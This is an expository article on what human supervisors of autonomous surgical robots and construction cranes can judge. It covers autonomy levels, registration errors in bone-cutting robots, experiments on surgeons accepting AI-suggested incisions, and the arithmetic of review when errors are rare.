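# What Human Supervisors of Autonomous Surgical Robots and Cranes Can Judge

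## What a supervisor is asked to judge

When a person supervises an autonomous machine, the machine plans or carries out part of a physical action, and the person can approve, stop or overrule it. A surgical robot may mill bone or guide a needle, and a crane may stack containers or work out the path of a suspended load. The supervisor no longer steers every movement and has to rely on a screen, a view of the tool or load, and whatever the machine reports about itself.

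In one kind of robotic knee replacement, software builds a three-dimensional model of the joint from a scan and works out which bone to remove so that the implant will fit. The surgeon looks at the planned cut on the model and can change the plan or accept it. In the operating theatre, the team aligns the scan with the real leg, a step called registration, and the robot then mills the bone. The TSolution One works roughly this way. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a machine that designs a plan for each patient and cuts by itself while the surgeon watches the monitor and the tool.

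On a building site, a lift supervisor looks at a different screen. This scene is invented, but planners do use software like this. The screen shows a mobile crane, a nine-tonne concrete panel on a lorry, and a line running from the lorry over the corner of a half-finished block to the floor where the panel belongs. It also shows the crane's reach at each point on the line, and the load as a percentage of what the load chart (the manufacturer's table of permitted weights) allows at that reach. The supervisor can accept the plan or send it back.

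### Two questions behind one approval

A supervisor who accepts a surgical robot's or a crane's plan answers an ethical question and a factual one at once. The ethical question is whether anyone should do the operation or lift at all, for whose benefit, at whose risk and with whose consent. The factual question is whether the machine will do what the picture of the plan shows, and whether that is safe.

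In a knee replacement, the ethical part includes whether the patient wants a new joint enough to accept the risk of infection and a slow recovery. On a construction site, it includes whether anyone should be working under the load's path. Unlike the patient, who has signed a consent form, a scaffolder two floors down or a pedestrian outside the site fence probably hasn't agreed to any risk.

According to *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026), surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome and must make sure that the robot's actions are appropriate, accurate and safe for each patient. These demands call for different skills. The surgeon is well placed to decide whether a cut is appropriate, because that depends on medical judgement and on what the patient wants. Accuracy has to be measured,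 and talking with the patient does not help the surgeon tell whether the computer has placed the scan two millimetres to one side.

The two questions depend on each other. Cutting closer to a nerve may remove more of a tumour, but whether that is worth the risk depends on how far the cutter strays from its planned path. A surgeon who misjudges that distance accepts a different risk from the one the patient was told about.

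### Where an action can go wrong

It helps to take the action apart. The faults below are illustrations, and a real plan could have several of them.

| Stage | A planned bone cut | A planned lift |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The patient would do as well without the operation | The lift could wait until the street is empty |
| Target | The implant is the wrong size or sits at the wrong angle | The floor cannot yet carry the panel |
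| Route | The cutter's path crosses a ligament | The load passes over people or close to a power line |
| Alignment with the real world | The scan sits two millimetres off the leg | The model lacks the scaffold that went up yesterday |
| Forces | The tool presses harder than the tissue can bear | The panel is heavier than the drawing states, or the ground gives way |
| Execution | The arm drifts or the leg moves | The load swings or a sling slips |

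Purpose falls mainly under the ethical question, and the remaining stages fall mainly under the factual one. The picture that the supervisor approves shows only a target and a route. It relies on assumptions about alignment and forces, and execution has not happened yet.

Cho and colleagues sort the technical faults into sensing, planning and acting. A sensing fault undermines every later step, even when the plan is good. An experienced surgeon working by hand notices small misalignments and compensates for them, whereas current robots typically carry out the plan without any independent check of the registration. Unless the system or a person detects a registration error, the robot will misplace the instrument or implant. People judging alignment from images have done better than chance but have not been reliable. Planning faults are hard to see because the software may provide no explanation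 for its choice of trajectory. Faults in acting leave the least time to respond because the harm occurs at the point of contact, and even a modest excess of force can injure a nerve or blood vessel.

### How much the machine does itself

Surgeons and engineers usually describe the division of labour by levels of autonomy. The scale comes from a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, which borrowed the idea from automated driving, as Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, recount. Its six levels run as follows:

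- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon alone controls the robot's motion.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the machine guides or steadies, and the surgeon keeps control throughout.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the machine carries out a single task and cannot alter the plan.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the machine can also plan a task and adjust the plan as it goes.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the machine plans and performs a sequence of tasks, replanning where necessary.
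- Level 5, full autonomy: the machine performs the whole operation.

Attanasio and colleagues also describe a difference between automatic and autonomous behaviour, which may matter more to a supervisor than the numbered level of autonomy. An automatic machine behaves predictably and fails if conditions change too much, while an autonomous machine changes its plan. In principle, a supervisor can inspect an automatic machine's whole path beforehand. Part of an autonomous machine's path has not been decided yet, so the supervisor is approving how the machine will choose it.

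Lee and colleagues applied a version of the scale to surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and identified 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 were a prostate-biopsy robot, a hair-transplant robot and the TSolution One. Level 2 included the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at level 3. The review counts models of robot, so a model used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one used in a handful.

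The levels are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Attanasio and colleagues generally put commercial robots at level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, from January 2026, still puts most of them there. Some of the gap comes from how level 0 is defined. Attanasio and colleagues include the da Vinci, whose instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements, while the table in *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* reserves level 0 for manual tools with no robot.

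Robots that cut bone under a surgeon's supervision have been rated at autonomy levels 2, 3 and 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* classes dental robots that prepare bone to an approved plan under continuous supervision as level 2. Lee and colleagues give the TSolution One level 3, partly because it also draws up the plan. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call robotic bone milling a level 4 action, even though the surgeon validates the plan and supervises. The FDA has held that no cleared system has any autonomy, since all of them need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That position is hard to reconcile with a surgeon watching a robot mill a bone, and Lee and colleagues argue that automated planning and execution now put it in doubt.

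It is more useful to describe a machine function by function, because that at least identifies the human jobs. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, recommends grading a medical machine on four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. In the knee case, the software generates the cut, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, proposes that every automated function come with a declaration of the conditions it needs, the ways it fails, the rights to override it and the supervisor accountable for it.

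New clearances have made the count of 49 out of date by 2026, but there is no obvious newer count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on it and reports no clinical use of a level 4 or 5 device. LEM Surgical (2026) announced one of the new clearances in June, the second for its spine robot Dynamis, which can hold a vertebra steady with one arm while another arm carries out the intervention. The announcement does not assign the robot a level.

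In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before sale, on topics including position control, software, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft leaves out autonomous robots, although the agency thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by the insurer Medmarc. The agency scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop as a forum for hearing from makers, clinicians and patients to help weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc notes that terminology is also on the agenda,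 which suggests that the agency had not yet settled its vocabulary for these machines.

Cranes have no scale that is as widely used, and their automation differs between ports and building sites. In some container ports, cranes stack boxes by themselves inside fenced yards while control-room staff handle the difficult cases. On building sites, a driver generally still works the controls. Software may help prepare the lift plan, which sets out the load, crane, position, ground, route, weather limits and roles. During the lift, a load limiter warns the driver or stops the crane when the load nears or exceeds the crane's rated capacity. So software helps generate the option, the lift supervisor selects it, the driver executes it, and the limiter checks the load against the capacity chart but cannot detect whether anyone is standing underneath.

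### Approving, overruling and stopping

A supervisor may have to decide whether to approve a movement before it starts, stop it while it is under way, or override the machine after it stops itself. There is usually time to look twice or ask a colleague before approving a movement, but there may be only a second or two to stop one. An override might be considered when a limiter cuts out a crane's hoist and the person in charge wants to finish the lift anyway.

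Two numbers describe how well a supervisor judges plans: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong plans the supervisor rejects, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct plans the supervisor rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a supervisor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If the two rates are equal, the supervisor's verdict carries no information about whether a plan is correct, because the supervisor is as likely to reject a correct plan as a wrong one.

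Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 plans and 20 are wrong (the figures are invented). A supervisor who catches 80% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones will reject 16 bad plans and 98 good ones. Four bad plans go ahead, and 86% of the rejections are mistakes. A supervisor who accepts every plan is right 98% of the time but catches none of the bad plans. If the machine improves until only two plans in 1,000 are wrong, and the first supervisor's two rates stay the same, more than 98% of that supervisor's rejections will be mistakes.

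That very likely makes a supervisor less willing to object over time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and the arithmetic shows how ordinary experience with a good machine could produce it even in a diligent supervisor. The two rates are also hard to measure in real work, because wrong proposals are rare and nobody can be sure which accepted plans were wrong. Experimenters therefore plant errors, often far more than a surgeon would meet in practice, and people who expect errors may look harder.

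When the machine refuses to act, the supervisor can err by overriding a correct refusal or by obeying a mistaken one. On a crane, the first error is usually much worse, because it can bring the crane down, while the second loses an hour. In surgery, waiting can also be dangerous, as when a robot refuses to move while the patient is bleeding. In both settings, the supervisor needs to know what triggered the refusal, since a faulty sensor and a real overload call for opposite responses.

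Stopping is mostly a matter of time. From the moment a movement starts to go wrong,

distance travelled = speed × (time to notice + time to react) + stopping distance.

Suppose a cutter advances at 5 millimetres a second, the surgeon needs one second to notice a fault and half a second to press the stop, and the tool then runs on for half a millimetre. The cutter travels 5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 8 millimetres before it stops. Cho and colleagues note that in orthopaedics and neurosurgery an error of millimetres can be catastrophic, and that removing bone is irreversible. To stop within one millimetre, with the same reaction times and run-on, the cutter could advance at only a third of a millimetre a second. A crane load moving at one metre a second, with three seconds to notice and react and a metre to brake, travels four metres, and it may still be swinging. That stopping distance is tolerable over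 an empty yard but too long beside a scaffold. Over a remote link, delay in the picture lengthens the time to notice, and delay in the command lengthens the time to react. Kelly reports that the FDA's draft sets out criteria for latency, among other things.

The time a supervisor takes to notice an error is the part of the response time that can grow without limit. If the scan is misaligned with the patient's leg, the monitor may show the cutter exactly on its planned path throughout the operation. The surgeon might still notice something wrong by looking at the bone, but by then the robot has begun to cut, so the misalignment has to be found before the cutter moves.

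## Bone-cutting robots: approving the plan and checking the alignment

ROBODOC, an early robot for hip replacement, operated on its first human patient in Sacramento, California, in 1992. Engineers at IBM and the University of California, Davis had developed it to mill a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of the artificial hip. Surgeons usually made that cavity by hand with a rasp, and the fit varied.

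Before the CT scan, a surgeon fixed metal pins in the patient's femur so that the scan showed the pins and the bone together. At a planning workstation, the surgeon tried stems of different sizes in the three-dimensional image, shifted and turned them, and approved one position. In the operating theatre, the team clamped the femur to the robot and located the pins with a probe. The computer could then use the pins' positions to work out where the rest of the bone was. The robot milled the cavity by itself while the surgeon watched with a stop button within reach, and a sensor halted the cutter if the bone moved in its clamp.

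Bone is rigid, so two pins fixed in it are as far apart in the operating theatre as they were in the scan. If they are 180 millimetres apart in the scan but 183 when measured with the probe, at least one measurement is wrong, and a supervisor can see this without knowing anatomy. But the pins required an extra procedure and gave some patients knee pain. In later versions, the surgeon instead touches many points on the surface of the bone, and the computer fits those points to the surface in the scan. The TSolution One descends from ROBODOC, whose use in Germany ended in lawsuits.

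### From scan to saw

Stryker's Mako, a widely used current system, leaves the saw in the surgeon's hand. A knee replacement with it typically runs like this:

1. A CT scan captures the hip, knee and ankle. A specialist from the company usually prepares the bone model and a first plan.
2. The surgeon reviews the proposed implant size and the depth and angle of each cut, and edits them.
3. In theatre, the team fixes trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone for a camera to follow, and puts a small checkpoint pin in each bone.
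4. The surgeon swings the leg so that the computer can find the centre of the hip, marks the ankle, and touches some forty points on each bone with a tracked probe. The software fits the points to the scan.
5. The surgeon touches a few more points, and the screen shows how far each lies from the bone surface in the scan.
6. The surgeon bends and stresses the knee to see how much slack the ligaments leave, and may edit the plan again.
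7. The arm holds the saw in the planned plane while the surgeon pushes it through the bone. At the edge of the planned area the arm resists. Letting go of the trigger stops the blade.

So the surgeon approves the plan, the registration and the revised plan separately, and each approval requires different evidence. Alghamdi, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Dentistry*, describe the same division of labour in dental implant robots, which they call shared control. The clinician keeps authority over the procedure, and the device confines the movement to a planned corridor.

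Most spine robots do less of the cutting. The surgeon plans a path for each screw through the pedicle, a bridge of bone beside the spinal canal that may be only a few millimetres wider than the screw. The robot holds a tube at the planned place and angle, and the surgeon drills through it. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* puts accuracy verification in the same stage as registration, after planning and before instrument tracking. To register the patient, some systems take a new scan on the operating table. Others take X-rays during the operation and match them to the earlier CT scan. Engineers call this 2D/3D registration because it aligns flat images with a three-dimensional scan. This is the kind of registration that researchers have asked people to judge by eye.

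### Which edits are matters of preference

Measurement could settle some of what the surgeon approves at the planning screen, such as whether the software has traced the edge of the bone correctly and whether the implant overhangs the shin bone.

Surgeons disagree about the alignment goal for a knee, partly because many people's legs were never quite straight. Suppose a patient's leg bowed outwards by four degrees long before arthritis set in. A surgeon who follows mechanical alignment cuts the bones so that hip, knee and ankle fall on one line. This makes the leg straighter than before, but the surgeon may have to loosen ligaments. Kinematic alignment tries to restore the original four-degree bow. The ligaments then keep more of their natural tension, but the implant carries its load less evenly, and advocates of mechanical alignment worry that it will come loose sooner. Trials comparing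 the two have given mixed results. Mako can cut to either goal with the same precision, so its precision is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

Hip and spine surgery involve similar trade-offs. Lengthening the leg slightly can tighten the muscles around a new hip and make dislocation less likely, but it leaves the legs unequal in length. A thicker screw grips a vertebra better but leaves less bone between the thread and the nerve. Measurement can inform these choices, but someone still has to weigh a limp against a dislocation, and the patient has a claim to make that judgment.

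Surgeons often change the default plans that come with planning software, so developers have trained programs on past corrections. One way to score such a program is by how few changes surgeons still make to its proposals. This score helps show how much time the program saves, but it is little evidence of whether the edits help patients, because it treats the surgeon's final plan as correct and so counts every edit as an improvement.

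A count of edits also includes changes that reflect a surgeon's preference and don't correct a fault. Given the same default plan for the bow-legged patient, one surgeon might straighten the leg further and another might put some of the bow back, without either having caught a fault. A third surgeon who changes nothing may agree with the plan or may have barely looked at it. The edit rate is therefore a poor measure of how often surgeons catch faults. To find out whether edits improve results, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the edited or the unedited plan and follow their pain, movement and repeat operations for years, and such evidence is scarce.

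### A good plan in the wrong place

Registration computes a rule, T, for converting positions in the scan into positions in the room. Call the true rule T₀. If the planned cut is at point *p* in the scan, the robot goes to T(*p*), but the bone the surgeon meant to cut is at T₀(*p*). The distance between the two points is the error at the cut, and it remains however good the plan is.

Suppose the plan removes 9 millimetres from the end of the thigh bone to fit an implant 9 millimetres thick, but the registration places the bone 2 millimetres too close to the hip. The saw then removes 11 millimetres, leaving the patient with 2 millimetres of unplanned slack. The screen shows 9 millimetres throughout because the software measures the saw against the misplaced model.

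A rotational error is harder to spot because its effect grows with distance from the centre of rotation. The displacement is roughly that distance multiplied by the angle in radians. A one-degree error (about 0.0175 radians) doesn't move the centre, but it moves a point 100 millimetres away by about 1.7 millimetres. The registration can therefore look perfect at the point the surgeon checks even though it is wrong where the saw cuts.

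The boundary that keeps the saw in the planned area offers no protection here, because it shifts along with everything else. In their review of human oversight in orthopaedic and brain surgery, Cho and colleagues write that virtual boundaries in general keep tools away from delicate structures only if the robot's frame and the patient's anatomy line up accurately. They also observe that even sophisticated image-based systems commonly produce registration errors larger than clinicians can accept.

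A surgeon who holds the saw has some chance of noticing an error, because the blade may meet the bone in an odd place or the first slice may look too thick. But a two-millimetre error is easy to miss on a wet, exposed joint. If the robot cut too little bone, the surgeon can take another slice, but can't put bone back if it cut too much.

### Judging an overlay by eye

In 2D/3D registration, the computer looks for the position and orientation of the patient's bone that best explain the X-ray. Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, set out the ingredients. The unknown is a pose θ with six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. From the CT volume V, the computer generates an artificial X-ray P(V, θ) for a trial pose, and a similarity measure S compares it with the real X-ray I. A further term R discourages implausible poses. If lower values of S mean a closer match,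 the computer seeks

θ* = the pose that minimises S(I, P(V, θ)) + R(θ).

The screen then shows the result over the X-ray, and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. This check is less independent than it appears, because the supervisor is comparing the same two pictures that the computer has just compared. A wrong pose that produces a good match for S will often look good to a person too.

Some alignment errors are also hard to see on an X-ray. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* notes that flat X-rays carry no explicit depth information. For example, if the X-ray source is 700 millimetres from a vertebra and 1,000 millimetres from the detector, the shadow of a bony edge 30 millimetres off the central beam falls 30 × 1,000 / 700 = 42.9 millimetres from the centre of the picture. If the computer misplaces the vertebra sideways by 5 millimetres,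 the shadow moves by about 7 millimetres, which is easy to see. If it misplaces the vertebra by 5 millimetres along the beam, away from the source, the shadow falls at 30 × 1,000 / 705 = 42.6 millimetres, a shift of only about 0.3 millimetres.

A research group at Johns Hopkins University has run a series of experiments on how well people check alignment. Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023), in *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, showed 22 participants simulated registrations on 12 X-rays of the pelvis. They drew the misalignments from an estimate of the errors a registration program would plausibly make, which is a fairer test than arbitrary shifts. Participants saw a neutral display, one designed to guide attention, and one that suggested which features of the two images correspond.

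With all three displays, people separated larger from smaller errors better than chance. With a single limit for an acceptable registration, the correspondence display did best, at 65.1% accuracy. With a separate limit for each display, the attention-guiding display did best, at 70.4%, though scoring this way probably makes the results look better. On the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that belong in a category with the share of that category that people find, the attention-guiding display instead did best with the single limit and the correspondence display with the separate ones. The choice of display therefore matters somewhat, but none of the three came near the accuracy one would want before drilling beside the spinal cord.

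In *Feeling the Stakes* (2025), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested whether participants in a laboratory just don't try very hard. They recruited 21 people from a university population, trained them in an office on six cases, and then gave them six more, either back in the office or in a mock operating room. Participants judged the registration of a single vertebra before a needle went in. When they accepted a registration in the mock operating room, a real robot arm mimicked the insertion on a draped dummy, whereas in the office only a message appeared on the screen.

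The researchers dropped three people whose answers about where they had been did not fit their assigned room, which left nine in each group. The mock operating room changed how people behaved:

| Measure | Mock operating room | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to view the overlay and work the screen | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| "Careful" rating, out of 5 | 4.56 | 4.00 |
| Perceived impact of the decision, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.00 |
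| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.48 | 3.33 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 70% |

The differences in clicks, care and perceived impact were statistically significant, but those in confidence and accuracy were not. Workload also rose more since training in the mock operating room. Cho and colleagues attribute the similar accuracy to the difficulty of the task. If they are right, accuracy is limited by how much information the picture contains, and more effort can't improve it.

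I think that is too strong a conclusion to rest on nine people a side.

Given the reported averages and spreads, the true effect of the mock operating room could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points worse to 20 points better. The paper also reports sensitivity (0.70 in the mock operating room, 0.57 in the office) and specificity (0.77 and 0.83) without defining which outcome counts as positive. People in the mock operating room therefore missed either 30% or 23% of the bad registrations, depending on the definition.

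How people look at the images may matter more than how many times they click. In the gaze study, Cho and colleagues tracked participants' eyes during the same kind of task. More fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) were associated with a smaller error of assessment (coefficient −0.219, p = 0.016). The analysis kept only 10 of 22 participants and shows only a correlation, so making people look longer might not make them more accurate. A system might still use fixations to flag a hurried look.

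### Adding an AI to the judgement

The same laboratory then trained an AI model to judge registrations and compared it with people. Five engineers judged whether registrations were within a limit of 2 millimetres, working alone, with the AI's verdict, or with the verdict and an explanation of it. They made 12 judgements in each condition. The researchers reported accuracy weighted by each registration category's share of cases. The two categories beyond the limit had shares of 53.4% and 18.8%, so rejecting every registration would score 72.2%.

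| Who or what decided | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 54.7% |
| Engineers with the AI's verdict | 71% |
| Engineers with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |
| Reject everything (calculated) | 72.2% |
| Accept everything (calculated) | 27.8% |

The engineers did worse than the blanket rule in all three conditions, and the AI beat the rule by less than four points. The rule would be useless in an operating room, because the team would keep re-registering the patient and never start the operation.

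The rule scores well only because most of the test cases were bad. With these shares,

accuracy = 0.722 × catch rate + 0.278 × (1 − false-rejection rate).

An AI would score 76% if it caught every bad registration but also rejected 86% of the good ones, or if it caught 67% of the bad ones and never rejected a good one. A surgeon would want to know which kind of AI they were using, but can't tell from the accuracy figure alone. The engineers' 54.7%, calculated with the same formula, looks even worse, because someone who rejected 61% of the cases at random would expect to match it.

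The researchers also reported better sensitivity, precision and specificity when people worked with the AI than when either worked alone. This is hard to reconcile with the AI alone having higher accuracy than the team. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so a team that beats the AI on both must also have higher accuracy if the same weights are used for each. The comparison probably mixes conditions or weightings.

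With only sixty judgements per condition, each accuracy figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way even if the judgements were independent, which they weren't. The three-point gap between the AI with and without explanations could therefore easily be due to chance. The 16-point gain from adding the AI's verdict is more promising, but by the same rough calculation it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Participants said they understood the AI better when it gave explanations, though they were no more accurate, and they found the work less demanding with the AI than without it. None of them was a surgeon. Surgeons know the anatomy better, so they might be more accurate, and they might also defer to the AI more or less often.

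### Replacing the eye with a measurement

The probe check in step 5 of the Mako procedure avoids much of this trouble because it compares the scan with the bone itself. The surgeon touches the bone with the probe and reads off a distance. If the tip is resting on bone but the screen shows it 3 millimetres above, the registration or the tracking is wrong.

The errors this check can detect depend on where the surgeon touches the bone. On a smooth surface, the distance measures only the part of the error perpendicular to the surface. A 2-millimetre shift at 60 degrees to the perpendicular therefore measures as 1 millimetre, and a shift along the surface isn't detected. The shaft of the thigh bone is nearly a cylinder, so any number of touches on it can miss that the model has slid along the shaft. A pose (position and orientation) has six unknowns and each touch on a surface gives one measurement,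 so the surgeon needs at least six well-spread touches to detect every small shift and rotation. A distinct landmark, such as a pin or a sharp bony corner, fixes a position in all three directions. Three such landmarks are enough if they don't lie on one line, and it helps if they surround the place where the saw will cut.

The checkpoint pins from step 3 show only whether a tracker has shifted since the pins were recorded. The system records where each pin lies relative to the tracker on the same bone. If someone knocks the tracker during the operation, the probe will no longer find the pin at its recorded position. A passed check does not prove that the alignment is good, because a registration that was wrong from the start will also pass if the pin and tracker have not moved relative to each other.

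The case for probe checks rests mainly on this geometry and on routine use. Alghamdi and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which robot-assisted dental implants were placed closer to the plan than freehand ones but took longer, partly because of set-up and verification. The extra time can tempt surgeons to check less, so it would be worth measuring how often they accept a bad reading because the theatre is running late.

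To produce an uncertainty display, the computer tries poses near the one it has chosen and counts how many fit the X-ray almost as well. In the vertebra example, many positions along the beam would fit, so the display could warn that depth is doubtful. Cho and colleagues report in their review that their own group has measured how such uncertainty relates to actual accuracy, and that other researchers have mapped it across the surgical field during a virtual tumour operation. A map suits a surgeon better than a single score, because a registration may be accurate at one end of a bone and poor at the other. As the review describes it, neither piece of work shows that surgeons reject more bad registrations as a result.

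The display can also show high confidence in a position that is several centimetres off. This can happen when the program matches the wrong vertebra, because neighbouring vertebrae look alike and every pose near the wrong match may fit much worse. People make this mistake too. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* cites reports that nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons have operated on the wrong vertebra at least once. Counting the vertebrae from a fixed landmark guards against this error, but a more precise estimate of uncertainty probably does not.

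According to the review by Cho and colleagues, a 2015 method for automatic verification relied on restrictive assumptions and failed in over 6% of cases even in the setting it was designed for. They take this as evidence that algorithms alone are inadequate. A 6% failure rate is certainly too high for a lone safeguard, but it is a weak argument for having people check by eye instead, because the people in the Johns Hopkins experiments were wrong in roughly 30% of cases or more. The tasks differed too much to compare the two rates directly.

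The same review is more positive about augmented reality, which overlays the computer's model on the surgeon's view of the patient. Studies found that it helped people line up virtual and physical objects more precisely and target landmarks on the skull more accurately. But people who are good at making an alignment may still fail to notice when one is wrong. The review also suggests that surgeons could preview the robot's movements in a simulated copy of the patient. A preview can reveal an awkward path or a collision, but if it uses the same registration as the robot, it will show the cut in the intended place even when the registration is wrong.

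An older remedy in spine surgery is to put a thin wire or the drill guide in place and take a fresh X-ray before drilling. The X-ray shows the metal and the bone together, and their positions in the image don't depend on the computer's alignment. The surgeon still judges by eye, but is now judging where the wire or guide lies in the bone. A second X-ray from the side deals with most of the depth problem. The X-rays add radiation exposure and take a few minutes.

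All of these instruments need a pass mark, and regulators have not set one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, warns that registration failures can lead directly to surgical errors and that current regulation lacks standardised measures of registration performance. A hospital can set its own limit for its robot, say 1 millimetre at each of six points near the cut. It also needs to decide beforehand what happens when a reading fails. Alghamdi and colleagues recommend strict checkpoints for robotic jaw surgery, with a clear protocol for switching to another method when confidence in the alignment drops. Under such a rule, a surgeon who gets a 1.4-millimetre reading registers the bone again or finishes with conventional instruments, even if the picture looks fine.

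## Surgeons accepting or rejecting an AI's proposed cut

A surgeon supervising a bone-cutting robot can touch the bone with a probe and read off an error in millimetres. Surgeons have no equally definite check for soft tissue. In a gallbladder removal, fat and a thin membrane hide the small duct and the artery that the surgeon means to cut, so the surgeon has to work out where they run. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, lies close by, and cutting it by mistake can lead to major repair surgery. A program that draws a suggested incision on the camera picture might prevent some of these mistakes, but it might also cause some if surgeons can't tell a good line from a bad one.

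In an experiment reported by Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, nineteen surgeons judged mock-ups of an AI's suggested incisions, overlaid on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises the experiment for a surgical newsletter.

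Those percentages fit about 231 judgements, which would divide like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overlay | about 123 | about 37 |
| Wrong overlay | 43 | 28 |

Someone who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons, but would also have accepted all 71 wrong lines.

### Telling good lines from bad

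The surgeons' results depended on how well they could tell the lines apart and on how readily they said yes. Psychologists separate the two with a simple model. Each line gives the surgeon an impression of safety, and the impressions scatter in a bell curve. Correct lines look safer on average, so their curve sits further along, but the two curves overlap. The surgeon accepts any line that looks safer than some personal threshold. The discrimination index d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

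d′ = z(share of correct lines accepted) − z(share of wrong lines accepted).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the surgeons, d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47.

A d′ of 0 would mean surgeons accepted wrong lines as often as correct ones. A surgeon with a d′ of 2 might accept 84% of the correct lines and 16% of the wrong ones. Under the same model, a surgeon shown one correct and one wrong line side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time with a d′ of 0.47 and 92% of the time with a d′ of 2.

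With the same d′ and a threshold halfway between the curves, the surgeons would have accepted 59% of the correct lines and 41% of the wrong ones. They accepted more of both, which fits the automation bias in the article's title. But about seven lines in ten were correct, so some leaning toward acceptance was reasonable. With discrimination this weak, a surgeon who only wanted to judge as many lines correctly as possible should have accepted nearly all of them. A stricter threshold would have rejected more wrong lines, but also more correct ones. That may be the right trade in an operation, because a cut bile duct is far worse than a delay.

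The figure of 0.47 is also rough. Even if every judgement were independent, the plausible range would be about 0.1 to 0.8, and the judgements aren't independent, because the same surgeons and frames recur throughout the data. One frame with an especially convincing wrong line could shift the result noticeably.

Another problem with pooling is that it ignores differences between surgeons. Suppose one surgeon accepts 93% of correct lines and 69% of wrong ones, while a stricter colleague accepts 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of about 1, but pooling their answers in equal numbers gives a d′ of 0.76, which understates how well both of them judge. Pooling could also hide a few surgeons who judge lines well among many who barely can. A hospital would need the individual figures to decide who should supervise such a program.

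### What review is worth when errors are rare

About 31% of the overlays in the experiment were wrong, which would be intolerable in a real product. Suppose instead that a program makes 1,000 proposals and 5% are wrong. At the rates measured in the experiment, surgeons would reject about 20 of the 50 wrong proposals and about 219 of the 950 correct ones. About 761 proposals would go ahead, including 30 wrong ones, so review would lower the error rate only from 5% to about 4%.

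The same calculation for other error rates, always per 1,000 proposals, gives:

| Proposals that are wrong | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones rejected | Errors among accepted proposals | Errors among rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 122 | 159 | 26% | 43% |
| 5% | 20 | 219 | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 4 | 229 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 231 | 0.08% | 0.17% |

Whatever the AI's error rate, review multiplies the odds that an accepted proposal is wrong by about 0.79, which is the acceptance rate for wrong proposals (0.606) divided by the rate for correct ones (0.769). A surgeon with a d′ of 2, who accepted 84% of correct proposals and 16% of wrong ones, would multiply those odds by 0.19. If 5% of all proposals were wrong, about 1% of the ones this surgeon accepted would be wrong.

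The last column matters because the surgeon still has to cut somewhere after rejecting a proposal. If the surgeon's replacement lines are wrong 10% of the time, then for the program that is wrong 5% of the time, replacing the 219 good proposals introduces about 22 errors and replacing the 20 bad ones removes about 18, so review makes things slightly worse. If all errors do equal harm, review helps only when the surgeon's replacement lines are wrong less often than the rejected proposals, which here means less than 8.2% of the time. For a program that is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is 1.7%.

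So a reviewer who improves results with a mediocre program can worsen them with a good one, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. Dropping the review still isn't safe, because nobody knows a program's error rate for certain in a new hospital or on unusual anatomy, and a surgeon might catch the worst errors much more often than typical ones. The arithmetic suggests that a rejection should usually lead to a closer look before anyone chooses a different cut.

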